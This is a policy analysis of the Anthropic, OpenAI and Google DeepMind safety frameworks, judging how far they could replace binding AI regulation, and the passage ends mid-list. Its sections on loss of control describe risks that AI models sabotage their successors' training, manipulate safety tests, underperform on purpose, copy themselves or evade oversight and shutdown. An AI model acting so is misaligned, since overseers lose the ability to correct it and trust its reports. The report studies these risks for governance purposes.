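# Company frontier safety frameworks as a substitute for binding AI regulation: what they cover and what they omit

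## What frontier safety frameworks are and what a substitute for law would have to do

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out which severe dangers it looks for in its most capable models and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. When the first one appeared in September 2023, no law required companies to write one. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have since built on these documents. Anyone judging whether AI needs binding regulation (rules made by a public authority that a company cannot change and that carry penalties) therefore has to judge how far the companies' own rules already do what regulation would.

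A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it today. The international commitments described below apply only to frontier models, so they do not cover a simple program that ranks job applicants, however much harm it does.

### One danger, worked through

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an early proposal for frontier safety frameworks, gives the example of a company that is training a language model and worries that the model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory steps of making a biological weapon. METR, which was then called ARC Evals, is a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

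The company first sets a capability threshold, which describes the level of ability that would worry it, and commits to test its models for that ability. If a model has reached the threshold, two safeguards must be in place. First, monitoring, usage limits and training to refuse must together stop every user, inside the company or outside it, from using that ability. Second, security must be strong enough that no malicious outsider can steal the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model and can remove its refusals.

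METR attached a different consequence to each failure. A company that cannot block the harmful use must not deploy the model, even to its own staff. A company that cannot protect the weights must secure them as well as it can and stop developing models with the same ability until its security is adequate. A company that can do both may keep selling the model, which matters commercially because METR expected models with the dangerous knowledge to also have very useful medical knowledge.

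Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR with the framing of its proposal, later gave this structure its usual name, the if-then commitment. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) summarises his argument that such commitments let people prepare for a catastrophe without first agreeing on whether one is near. Someone who wants a moratorium on AI development and someone who thinks the worry premature can both accept the same commitment, and test results will determine whether it requires action.

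The argument depends on evaluations being accurate enough. METR made this a condition of its own version, and conceded that the science was very new and might produce missed warnings or constant false alarms. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models in 2025 because their testing could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. None of the three had shown that its model was dangerous, but each acted because it could no longer show that the model was safe.

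### From one company's policy to a summit pledge

Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023. It had developed the policy with METR, which published its own general proposal later that month. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the policy's most notable part as a commitment to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever the company could not keep up with its own safety procedures. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework later that year. By the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google had a document too, and these were the only three companies that did, according to a forum post from that month, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*.

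The Seoul summit made the practice something like an industry norm. The British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM, Inflection AI, Cohere, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Naver, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute (from the United Arab Emirates) and Zhipu (from China). Four more companies joined later. They are 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia, based on a comparison of the original list with METR's later ones.

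The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which AGORA reproduces in an unofficial copy, commits them to name thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds, and give the public some account of how they are doing so. Its strongest promise is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold. The text describes the commitments as voluntary and contains no penalty for breaking them.

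*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the non-profit SaferAI, lists twelve companies that had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six signatories had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Zhang and colleagues count eight that had not, and the difference seems to be IBM and Samsung. According to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM only summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

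There is little sign that the count rose in the first half of 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to 3 June, graded nine companies and found no published framework at Z.ai (the new name of Zhipu), Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. It advised Mistral to publish a full one. The index does not cover the other four defaulters, so one of them may have published something since. The count also includes only published documents. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU's AI Office a framework, which the public may never see.

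The number of company frameworks rose from three at the time of Seoul to twelve by the end of 2025. This suggests that the pledge prompted companies to act, though legislation was taking shape over the same months and may also have prompted them. The count is a poor guide to what the frameworks contain. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds capability thresholds in nine of the twelve documents and conditions for halting development in eight. The frameworks from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia have no capability thresholds, so they lack the "if" of an if-then commitment. A statute can bind every developer that does business where it applies, but a pledge covers only the companies that make it. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed at Seoul, though both signed a separate set of Chinese industry commitments in December 2024.

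### Stopgap, raw material or replacement

People who praise the frameworks can be making quite different claims, and evidence for one is often used to support another.

The most modest claim for frameworks is that they are worth having until a legislature acts. METR took this position from the start. It called its proposal a first step that safety-minded developers could take by themselves, and it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. "We don't intend them as a substitute for regulation, now or in the future", it wrote. METR revised that paragraph in October 2023 because readers had worried that it would appear to offer frameworks as a good substitute for regulation. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the Seoul commitments and said in the same statement that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany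 them.

METR wanted more than promises because of competition. A cautious developer might slow down while a reckless one raced ahead, leaving the world no safer. So METR suggested that companies include an exception in their frameworks. In some scenarios, a developer could continue its work if it judged its rivals' work unacceptably dangerous and had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe. Such clauses, here called competitor clauses, let a company's safeguards depend on what others do. They make sense in a stopgap, because only an outside authority can hold all the competitors to the same rule.

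A second group values the frameworks as a basis for law. Nobody in 2023 knew which tests to run, how often to run them, or which safeguards suited which danger, so a regulator starting from nothing would have had to guess. METR's plan was for several companies to write policies, for outsiders to compare and criticize them, and for companies to learn in practice what worked. Regulators could then borrow the tested parts and hire the people who had run them, though METR expected that regulators would probably want stricter standards than the companies had set. Dan Hendrycks, speaking at Seoul as safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments helped lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators make frameworks mandatory. The prediction that frameworks would feed into regulation has held up well, since California's Senate Bill 53 (SB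 53), New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice all require a framework in some form.

The most important claim here is that frameworks can replace law because they work well enough to make binding regulation unnecessary. Few people defend this claim openly. No company argues for it in the Seoul press release, and IBM's representative supported "effective regulation coupled with corporate accountability". More often, people arrive at the position without arguing for it. A government that collects pledges and then passes no law has replaced law with pledges, even if it didn't intend to. For *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether the voluntary ones were enough. The department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

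Each claim needs a different amount of proof. The stopgap claim holds if companies behave somewhat better with a framework than without one, and the precautions of 2025 are fair evidence that they do. The raw-material claim holds if frameworks produce tests and procedures that a regulator can use, even if companies break their promises, because a regulator learns from failures too. The replacement claim needs far more proof, because companies would have to follow their frameworks even when compliance is expensive, when a rival is ahead, and when the people in charge would rather not comply, which are the conditions legislatures write statutes for.

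### Six questions to put to a framework

A statute normally settles which harms it covers, how precise the trigger is, whether the duty is firm, who checks compliance, what the penalty for a breach is, and who may change the rule. A substitute for law would have to settle these questions about as well as a statute does.

A company chooses which harms its safety framework covers, whereas a legislature makes that choice for a law, and companies that want a harm left out can only lobby. In METR's December 2025 comparison, Google DeepMind tracked five kinds of danger and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, tracked two.

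Precision matters because a vague rule leaves more to whoever interprets it. A drink-driving law sets a blood-alcohol limit that a driver, a police officer and a judge can all apply with the same result. Many statutes are vaguer and ask for "reasonable care", but courts work out over the years what the phrase requires. When a capability threshold is vague, the company that wrote it also decides whether its model has crossed it.

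The Seoul text is also less firm than a law would be. Legislators write "shall" and usually spell out any exceptions. The Seoul text uses "as appropriate" four times, including in the passage on whether home governments should have a say in setting the thresholds, so a signatory can leave its government out and still comply with the wording.

A law can let inspectors demand documents to check compliance and let courts settle disputes. The Seoul signatories promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models. Voluntary access can be slow to arrive. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly.

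A company that breaches a statute can be fined, ordered to pay damages or barred from selling its product, whereas one that breaks a purely voluntary policy loses some reputation and perhaps some staff. California has narrowed this gap with SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. However, Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation.

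The power to change the rule may be the hardest of the six for a voluntary document to match. A company can amend its framework whenever it likes, without the public vote needed to amend a statute, and the only condition in the Seoul text is that it publish its reasons. Bengio and colleagues note that voluntary measures may be more adaptable, which is useful because tests written for the models of 2023 were soon out of date. But companies can also drop the promises that are hardest to keep. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues report that it cited collective action problems, meaning that one company's restraint achieves little if the others do not join in.

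Actual statutes also settle some of the six matters better than others. SB 53 requires developers to publish and comply with their frameworks and sets a penalty, but it lets each developer choose the thresholds it must describe. It is most useful to compare frameworks with laws like this one, and a framework may do tolerably on one of the six questions and badly on another.

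## How the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks turn a danger into a decision

Each time a company with a safety framework builds a stronger model, it must decide which dangers to test for, how much ability is too much, what protection the model then needs, who may approve it and what to tell the public. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make these decisions differently. If a model could help an expert design a new and highly dangerous pathogen, OpenAI would have to stop development under its written framework. Anthropic would extend its existing safeguards to more kinds of use, and Google DeepMind would have to secure the model's weights before continuing development.

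### The texts in force in December 2026

Anthropic's most recent policy appears to be version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026. Its changelog lists five versions between late February and early July. Google DeepMind's latest framework seems to be version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April.

OpenAI issued version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025 and announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a text largely from 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, links the rewrite to Astra, a model that had come close to the framework's top level for cyberattack.

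OpenAI seems not to have published the new text by the start of December, and it has kept using version 2's levels. It announced Astra's top rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. On 5 November it gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

Some of OpenAI's later posts hint at what the rewrite may contain. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI says in the post that it is working on a framework to codify the practice. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, groups the company's controls by stage, with sandboxes during research,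 alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. Most of the duties in version 2 begin at release, so a rewrite along these lines would move the decision earlier.

OpenAI also has a second document in force, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to explain how it meets legal duties, including those under California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic similarly deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Anyone comparing a framework with a law should therefore check which document a promise is in, because a company may make its best-known promises in the document it wrote for its own purposes and leave them out of the one it wrote for regulators.

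### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations to the industry

Until February 2026 Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Its current policy splits that promise in two. A table lists capability thresholds alongside the safeguards Anthropic plans to have and the safeguards it thinks every frontier developer should have. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans regardless of other companies. It does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if other companies do not, though it hopes to persuade them through example, technical work and advocacy.

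The table has four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets, so that sabotage by them could make a later catastrophe much more likely. For now, Anthropic sees this danger mainly inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with its successors' training or with the evidence about its own safety. The fourth covers AI that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams.

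The gap between Anthropic's plans and its recommendations widens as the danger grows. At the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously but does not guarantee it. At the threshold for automated research, it recommends that a developer be able to argue that even a malicious insider with full access would get no significant help towards a catastrophe, and it includes the chief executive among the people internal controls must restrain. Its own plan is a list of projects: ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, systematic alignment assessments, and an internal team that is better at getting around the safeguards than the outside participants in its bug bounty programmes. A company could complete all of these projects without meeting the recommended standard.

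Anthropic does not name the tests that decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It dropped prespecified tests in October 2024 because, it said, its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. It now asks for a strong argument that the risk is under control, which means an obsolete test can't clear a dangerous model. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. Its preferred remedy is for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate, possibly under national regulation.

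Anthropic uses two recurring publications to hold itself to its plans. One of them, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than hard commitments. It promises to report whether it meets them and to try not to weaken a goal merely because it has missed it. Anthropic (2026) reports that by April 2026 it had met two goals, launching its planned "moonshot" research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Launching a project is an easy goal to meet, and Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects.

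The other publication is the Risk Report, which Anthropic promises every three to six months. It covers every model that is publicly available on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers models in internal use if Anthropic finds that their risks of sabotage or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. For each danger, Anthropic must set out its evidence, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. It must also disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described in the previous report. Anthropic can release a new model between reports, but it publishes a separate analysis at release if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

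Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who oversees the policy, approve each Risk Report and make the final decision on development and deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects part of the board. The board and the Trust must explicitly approve the decision only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create similar risks.

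Anthropic must obtain an outside review in one narrow case, when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. Since April 2026, the Trust can also demand a review. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see the report almost unredacted, have 30 days to comment publicly, and may criticise the company's conduct as well as its reasoning. But Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, so their comments may arrive after the decision. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished earlier in future. About once a year, it also commissions an outside check of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

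### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI uses inclusion criteria to decide which areas of ability to track, and it tracks three: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It regards a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical when it opens an unprecedented one.

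In cybersecurity, for example, a model is High if it can automate either whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

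OpenAI's framework bars it from deploying a model with High capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and requires suitable security controls during development. If the High capability is in cybersecurity, the framework also requires protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use, but for self-improvement it requires only the security controls.

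A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In all three areas, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 does not contain that standard. Its appendix gives required security practices and sample safeguards for High models only, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. Astra became Critical while OpenAI was still rewriting the document. The framework therefore has a firm trigger at the Critical level, but readers have to look in announcements about particular models to learn which safeguards OpenAI considers enough.

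OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written for regulators, does not include the instruction to halt. It repeats the High and Critical descriptions for weapons and cyberattack almost word for word as Tiers 2 and 3, but attaches a general rule to them. Under that rule, OpenAI does not deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and it may approve continued development if the risk is acceptable.

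The decision begins with automated tests, which OpenAI runs on every covered model before deployment. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. To try to measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses and gives it the best available supporting software. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. If the automated tests leave doubt, OpenAI can commission what it calls deep dives, such as laboratory studies or trials by outside experts.

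The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's safety leaders. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold and, if it has, examines a second report on the safeguards. In that report, OpenAI may argue that users cannot extract the dangerous ability, that monitoring will stop them before they do much harm, or that only trustworthy people will have access. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or call for stronger safeguards.

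The group cannot block a release. When OpenAI announced version 2, it made clear that final decisions rest with the company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses. The leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without consulting them. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team, the staff behind this process, in July 2026, but OpenAI denies this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

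For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each tracked area, its reasons for going ahead and, if the model is above the High threshold, a description of the safeguards. It may shorten or redact any of this to protect safety or intellectual property. Version 2 of the framework provides for outside testing only where OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available. OpenAI has since gone further in practice. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company. They will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Until the rewritten framework appears, the current one does not oblige OpenAI to keep them.

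### Google DeepMind's Critical and Tracked Capability Levels

Google DeepMind identifies risks, assesses a model without safeguards, applies safeguards, assesses the risk that remains and decides whether to accept it. It follows these steps for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined domain of machine-learning research and misalignment.

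Google's main threshold is the Critical Capability Level. To set one, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so. The April 2026 version of the framework added the Tracked Capability Level for significant risks that appear at a lower level of ability. So far Google has defined tracked levels for CBRN and for machine-learning research and misalignment. It applies the same general process at both levels but scales it to the risk, so a model at a tracked level gets a lighter version.

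Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. Later versions need another full assessment only if they have meaningful new abilities that Google believes could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Between full assessments, Google relies on alert thresholds, which it sets below the critical level so that they trigger before a model reaches it. When a model triggers an alert, Google examines it more closely and draws up a response plan. Most plans will involve safeguards, but if Google decides the model is still far from the critical level, it may simply move the alert threshold.

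When a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, Google must support its assessment of the remaining risk with a safety case. In its September post, OpenAI describes safety cases as comprehensive, structured and evidence-based arguments about risk, of the kind other safety-critical industries use. At a tracked level, Google assesses the remaining risk without a safety case. Google leaves approval to its own governance bodies, which can also let a small group of trusted testers try a model before the full assessment if they judge the remaining risk acceptable.

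The conditions for acceptance depend on what Google wants to do with the model. If the danger is misuse, Google must use measures such as refusal training and monitoring to bring the risk to an acceptable level before external release, but not before further development or internal use. If the danger comes from the model's ability to do machine-learning research, Google must also meet this condition before high-risk internal use, but not before further development. Security of the weights is a condition for both development and release. Google can meet it by reaching a recommended level of security or by judging that the existing level is adequate.

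Much therefore depends on what counts as "acceptable", which Google does not quantify. It acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and it wants safeguards to be proportionate to a model's expected impact, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Google covers disclosures in a separate part of the document, and publication is not one of the five steps.

### Help with a biological weapon under each framework

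Suppose tests suggest that a new model could guide someone with a biology degree through making a known pathogen. The model would be at or near the lower weapons threshold in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks. Anthropic's threshold applies when a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophe, and to use it. OpenAI's High level applies when a model gives "novice" users meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021. If it compared each model with the best tools of the day, every new model might add only a little and none would cross the threshold.

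OpenAI gives the most detail about its tests for this danger. The tests cover five stages of making a weapon (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and include questions about how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. OpenAI notes that some evaluations can show that a model is below a threshold, but a high score does not prove that the model has crossed it.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's upper thresholds both concern new weapons, but they describe the ability differently. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes could use it to develop and deploy a new weapon with effects at least comparable to those of COVID-19, without recruiting a leading specialist. With the AI models of 2023, the team would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred such specialists. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical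 level if it enables an expert to develop a new threat comparable to the agents that American health authorities class as most dangerous. It also reaches that level if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it could produce a regulated or new biological threat with no human help.

Because of that last condition, the two companies can classify the same model differently. If a model ran a laboratory by itself and produced a known, regulated pathogen, OpenAI would rate it Critical and have to halt development. The model would not necessarily cross Anthropic's upper threshold, because the pathogen would not be new.

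Google's two levels don't necessarily match either pair. Google treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one domain, which covers help with developing, preparing or carrying out an attack.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower level | Help for people with basic technical training | High: help for novices with known threats | Tracked level: significant risk |
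| Duty at the lower level | Keep filters, access controls and security at least as strong as now | Adequate misuse safeguards before external release; High-standard security | Acceptable remaining risk before external release; adequate security |
| Upper level | Model replaces a scarce specialist in work on a new weapon | Critical: new threat, or full production without humans | Critical level: enough ability for severe harm |
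| Duty at the upper level | Extend current protections to more uses; advise policymakers | Halt development until a Critical standard exists | As above, plus a safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or delegate; board can reverse | Internal governance bodies |

The three frameworks are most alike at the lower level, where each company would have to limit what outside users can do with the model and protect its weights. A user might notice little difference between the companies.

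Anthropic's plan for the upper level is milder than its recommendation to the industry. It recommends that even well-resourced attackers be unlikely to defeat the safeguards or misuse stolen weights, which it thinks would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans to have protections at least as strong as its current ones and to extend them to more kinds of use. It also plans to identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and give policymakers ideas for detecting and responding to them. It may pause if it thinks that is right, but the new-weapons threshold does not by itself oblige it to.

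OpenAI's halt is the strictest duty in the table, but it lasts only until the company specifies a standard that it considers sufficient. OpenAI's leadership also decides whether the model meets that standard. A regulator who wanted to copy the rule would have to supply the standard as well.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

The weapons thresholds rest on judgements about what a person could do with a model. Anthropic has tried to make its threshold for automated AI research numerical. It will treat the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It will also do so if the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities doubles and automated research is probably among the reasons.

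Anthropic uses an example to explain what doubling the rate of progress means. If developers use three times as much computing power each year, and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as productive, the "effective scaleup" is 3 × 3 = 9-fold a year. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, so the yearly scaleup would have to rise from 9-fold to about 81-fold (9 × 9).

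A year with an 18-fold scaleup is only about 1.3 times as fast as a year with a 9-fold one, not twice as fast. These gains multiply from year to year, so the right comparison is between their logarithms, and log 18 divided by log 9 is about 1.32.

Doubling researchers' productivity is a much easier target. Suppose AI tools double what a company's researchers can do, and algorithms then improve twice as fast, by 9-fold a year instead of 3-fold. If computing power still grows 3-fold, the total gain is 27-fold a year, which is 1.5 times the old rate because 27 is 9 to the power of 1.5. To reach 81-fold by speeding up algorithms alone, the company would need three years of algorithmic progress in one. Even 27-fold is probably too high, because researchers with twice as many ideas would still have to test them on the same computers.

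Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework referred to compressing two years of AI progress from 2018 to 2024 into one, which could mean either doubled progress or doubled productivity. In April 2026, Anthropic settled on doubled progress.

The new definition is still hard to apply because nobody can measure an effective scaleup directly. Computing power is fairly easy to count, but researchers have to infer the efficiency of algorithms from results, and there is no agreed scale for overall capability. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI has proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one candidate for shared benchmarks. OpenAI wants developers to use it alongside other evaluations.

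The baseline is also hard to establish. Anthropic compares current progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. As AI does more of the work, Anthropic can only guess at the first rate, because it can no longer observe progress without that help. It must also judge whether automation, rather than more staff or computers, plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and whether the trend is likely to produce further acceleration.

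In July 2026 Anthropic decided that its acceleration threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall rate stayed flat because other sources of progress had dried up. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a flat rate is weak evidence of that. The reasoning is sensible, but it means that AI could become essential to a company's research without meeting the acceleration test. The test for replacing all researchers might then be the only remaining way to detect that dependence.

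In February 2026, under an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

OpenAI sets different thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches its High level when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. A model reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. With Anthropic's example figures, progress at five times the normal rate would be a scaleup of 9 to the fifth power, or about 59,000-fold a year. The comparison is rough because the companies use different baselines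 and measures, but OpenAI's speed test clearly requires far more acceleration than Anthropic's. OpenAI's duty is also heavier, since it must halt development when a model reaches Critical.

Google can use evidence from its own work, as well as formal tests, to assess the danger from a model's ability to do machine-learning research. It expects no outsider to try significantly harder than Google itself to draw out this ability, so the speed of its own researchers is useful evidence. Weapons are different because an attacker might try harder than Google's testers.

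Most of that evidence is inside the companies, where outsiders will find it hard to check. This also limits outside review at Anthropic. An external reviewer must examine the full version of a heavily redacted Risk Report only if the company itself has concluded that a model is past the automated-research threshold, or if the Trust asks for a review. Whether a model has passed that threshold is the hardest thing Anthropic has to measure.

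## Which risks the frameworks cover and how other risks are excluded

A company's thresholds, tests and approvals apply only to the risks it has decided to track. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research. They differ on cyberattacks, nuclear weapons, manipulation and loss of control, where developers cannot reliably stop or correct an AI system that acts against their intentions. None of the three has a threshold for job loss or market concentration.

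The same is broadly true of other companies. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that company frameworks concentrate on a narrow set of risk domains, and Stelling and colleagues found that most companies track two to four.

### What each company tracks

In the table, "threshold with safeguards" means the company describes a worrying level of ability and attaches protective measures to it. "Threshold only" means it attaches assessment or reporting but no specific protection. A "research topic" is a danger the company studies without setting a threshold. "Absent" means the safety framework does not cover the danger, though the company may deal with it elsewhere.

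| Risk domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold with safeguards | Threshold with safeguards | Threshold with safeguards |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Absent | Research topic | Threshold with safeguards |
| Cyberattack | Absent | Threshold with safeguards | Threshold with safeguards |
| Automated AI research | Threshold with safeguards | Threshold with safeguards | Threshold with safeguards |
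| Loss of control | Threshold only | Research topic | Threshold with safeguards |
| Harmful manipulation | Absent | Absent | Threshold with safeguards (exploratory) |
| Discrimination at scale | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Child sexual exploitation | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The last two rows are there because a few other companies include those harms in their frameworks.

Anthropic's policy lists the fewest kinds of misuse. In March 2025 it had a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a group, but the current thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. It has no threshold for cyberattack, which OpenAI and Google both track. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover the dangers in its table of thresholds and may cover others, such as cyberattack. Anthropic must also publish the criteria it uses to choose which dangers to cover.

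Loss of control is the hardest row to grade. Anthropic has a threshold for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and at that threshold it plans to describe the models, its monitoring and the remaining risk in its Risk Reports. It expects to be able to argue that its models will not carry out catastrophic sabotage, but does not guarantee that it can, because models may learn to detect and manipulate tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, discusses monitoring, sandboxes and code review, so the company does have safeguards, but its plan for this threshold doesn't commit it to particular ones.

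OpenAI divides the same danger into four research topics: models acting alone over long periods, deliberately underperforming in tests, surviving and copying themselves without human help, and undermining safeguards. Until April 2025, some of these risks fell under a tracked category called Model Autonomy. OpenAI then split that category. It kept tracking self-improvement and moved the rest to research because it thought the threat models were not mature enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the April 2025 version, welcomes the new attention to misalignment during internal use but points out that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against it.

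OpenAI's practice now goes beyond its framework. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that it monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools, and that it thinks frontier training should have no live internet access. OpenAI also covers loss of control and harmful manipulation in the separate document it wrote for regulators.

Google has a tracked level for models that understand their own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out their significantly undermining human control. Once a model reaches this level, Google periodically assesses the risk and adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning, if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable without them. Its plan therefore differs fairly little from Anthropic's. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google wanted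 to address future models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

### How each company decides what to leave out

OpenAI has published the most explicit rules. It tracks a capability if the resulting risk meets five criteria, which it based partly on Meta's framework:

- **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI leads to a severe harm in that area.
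- **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for the harm.
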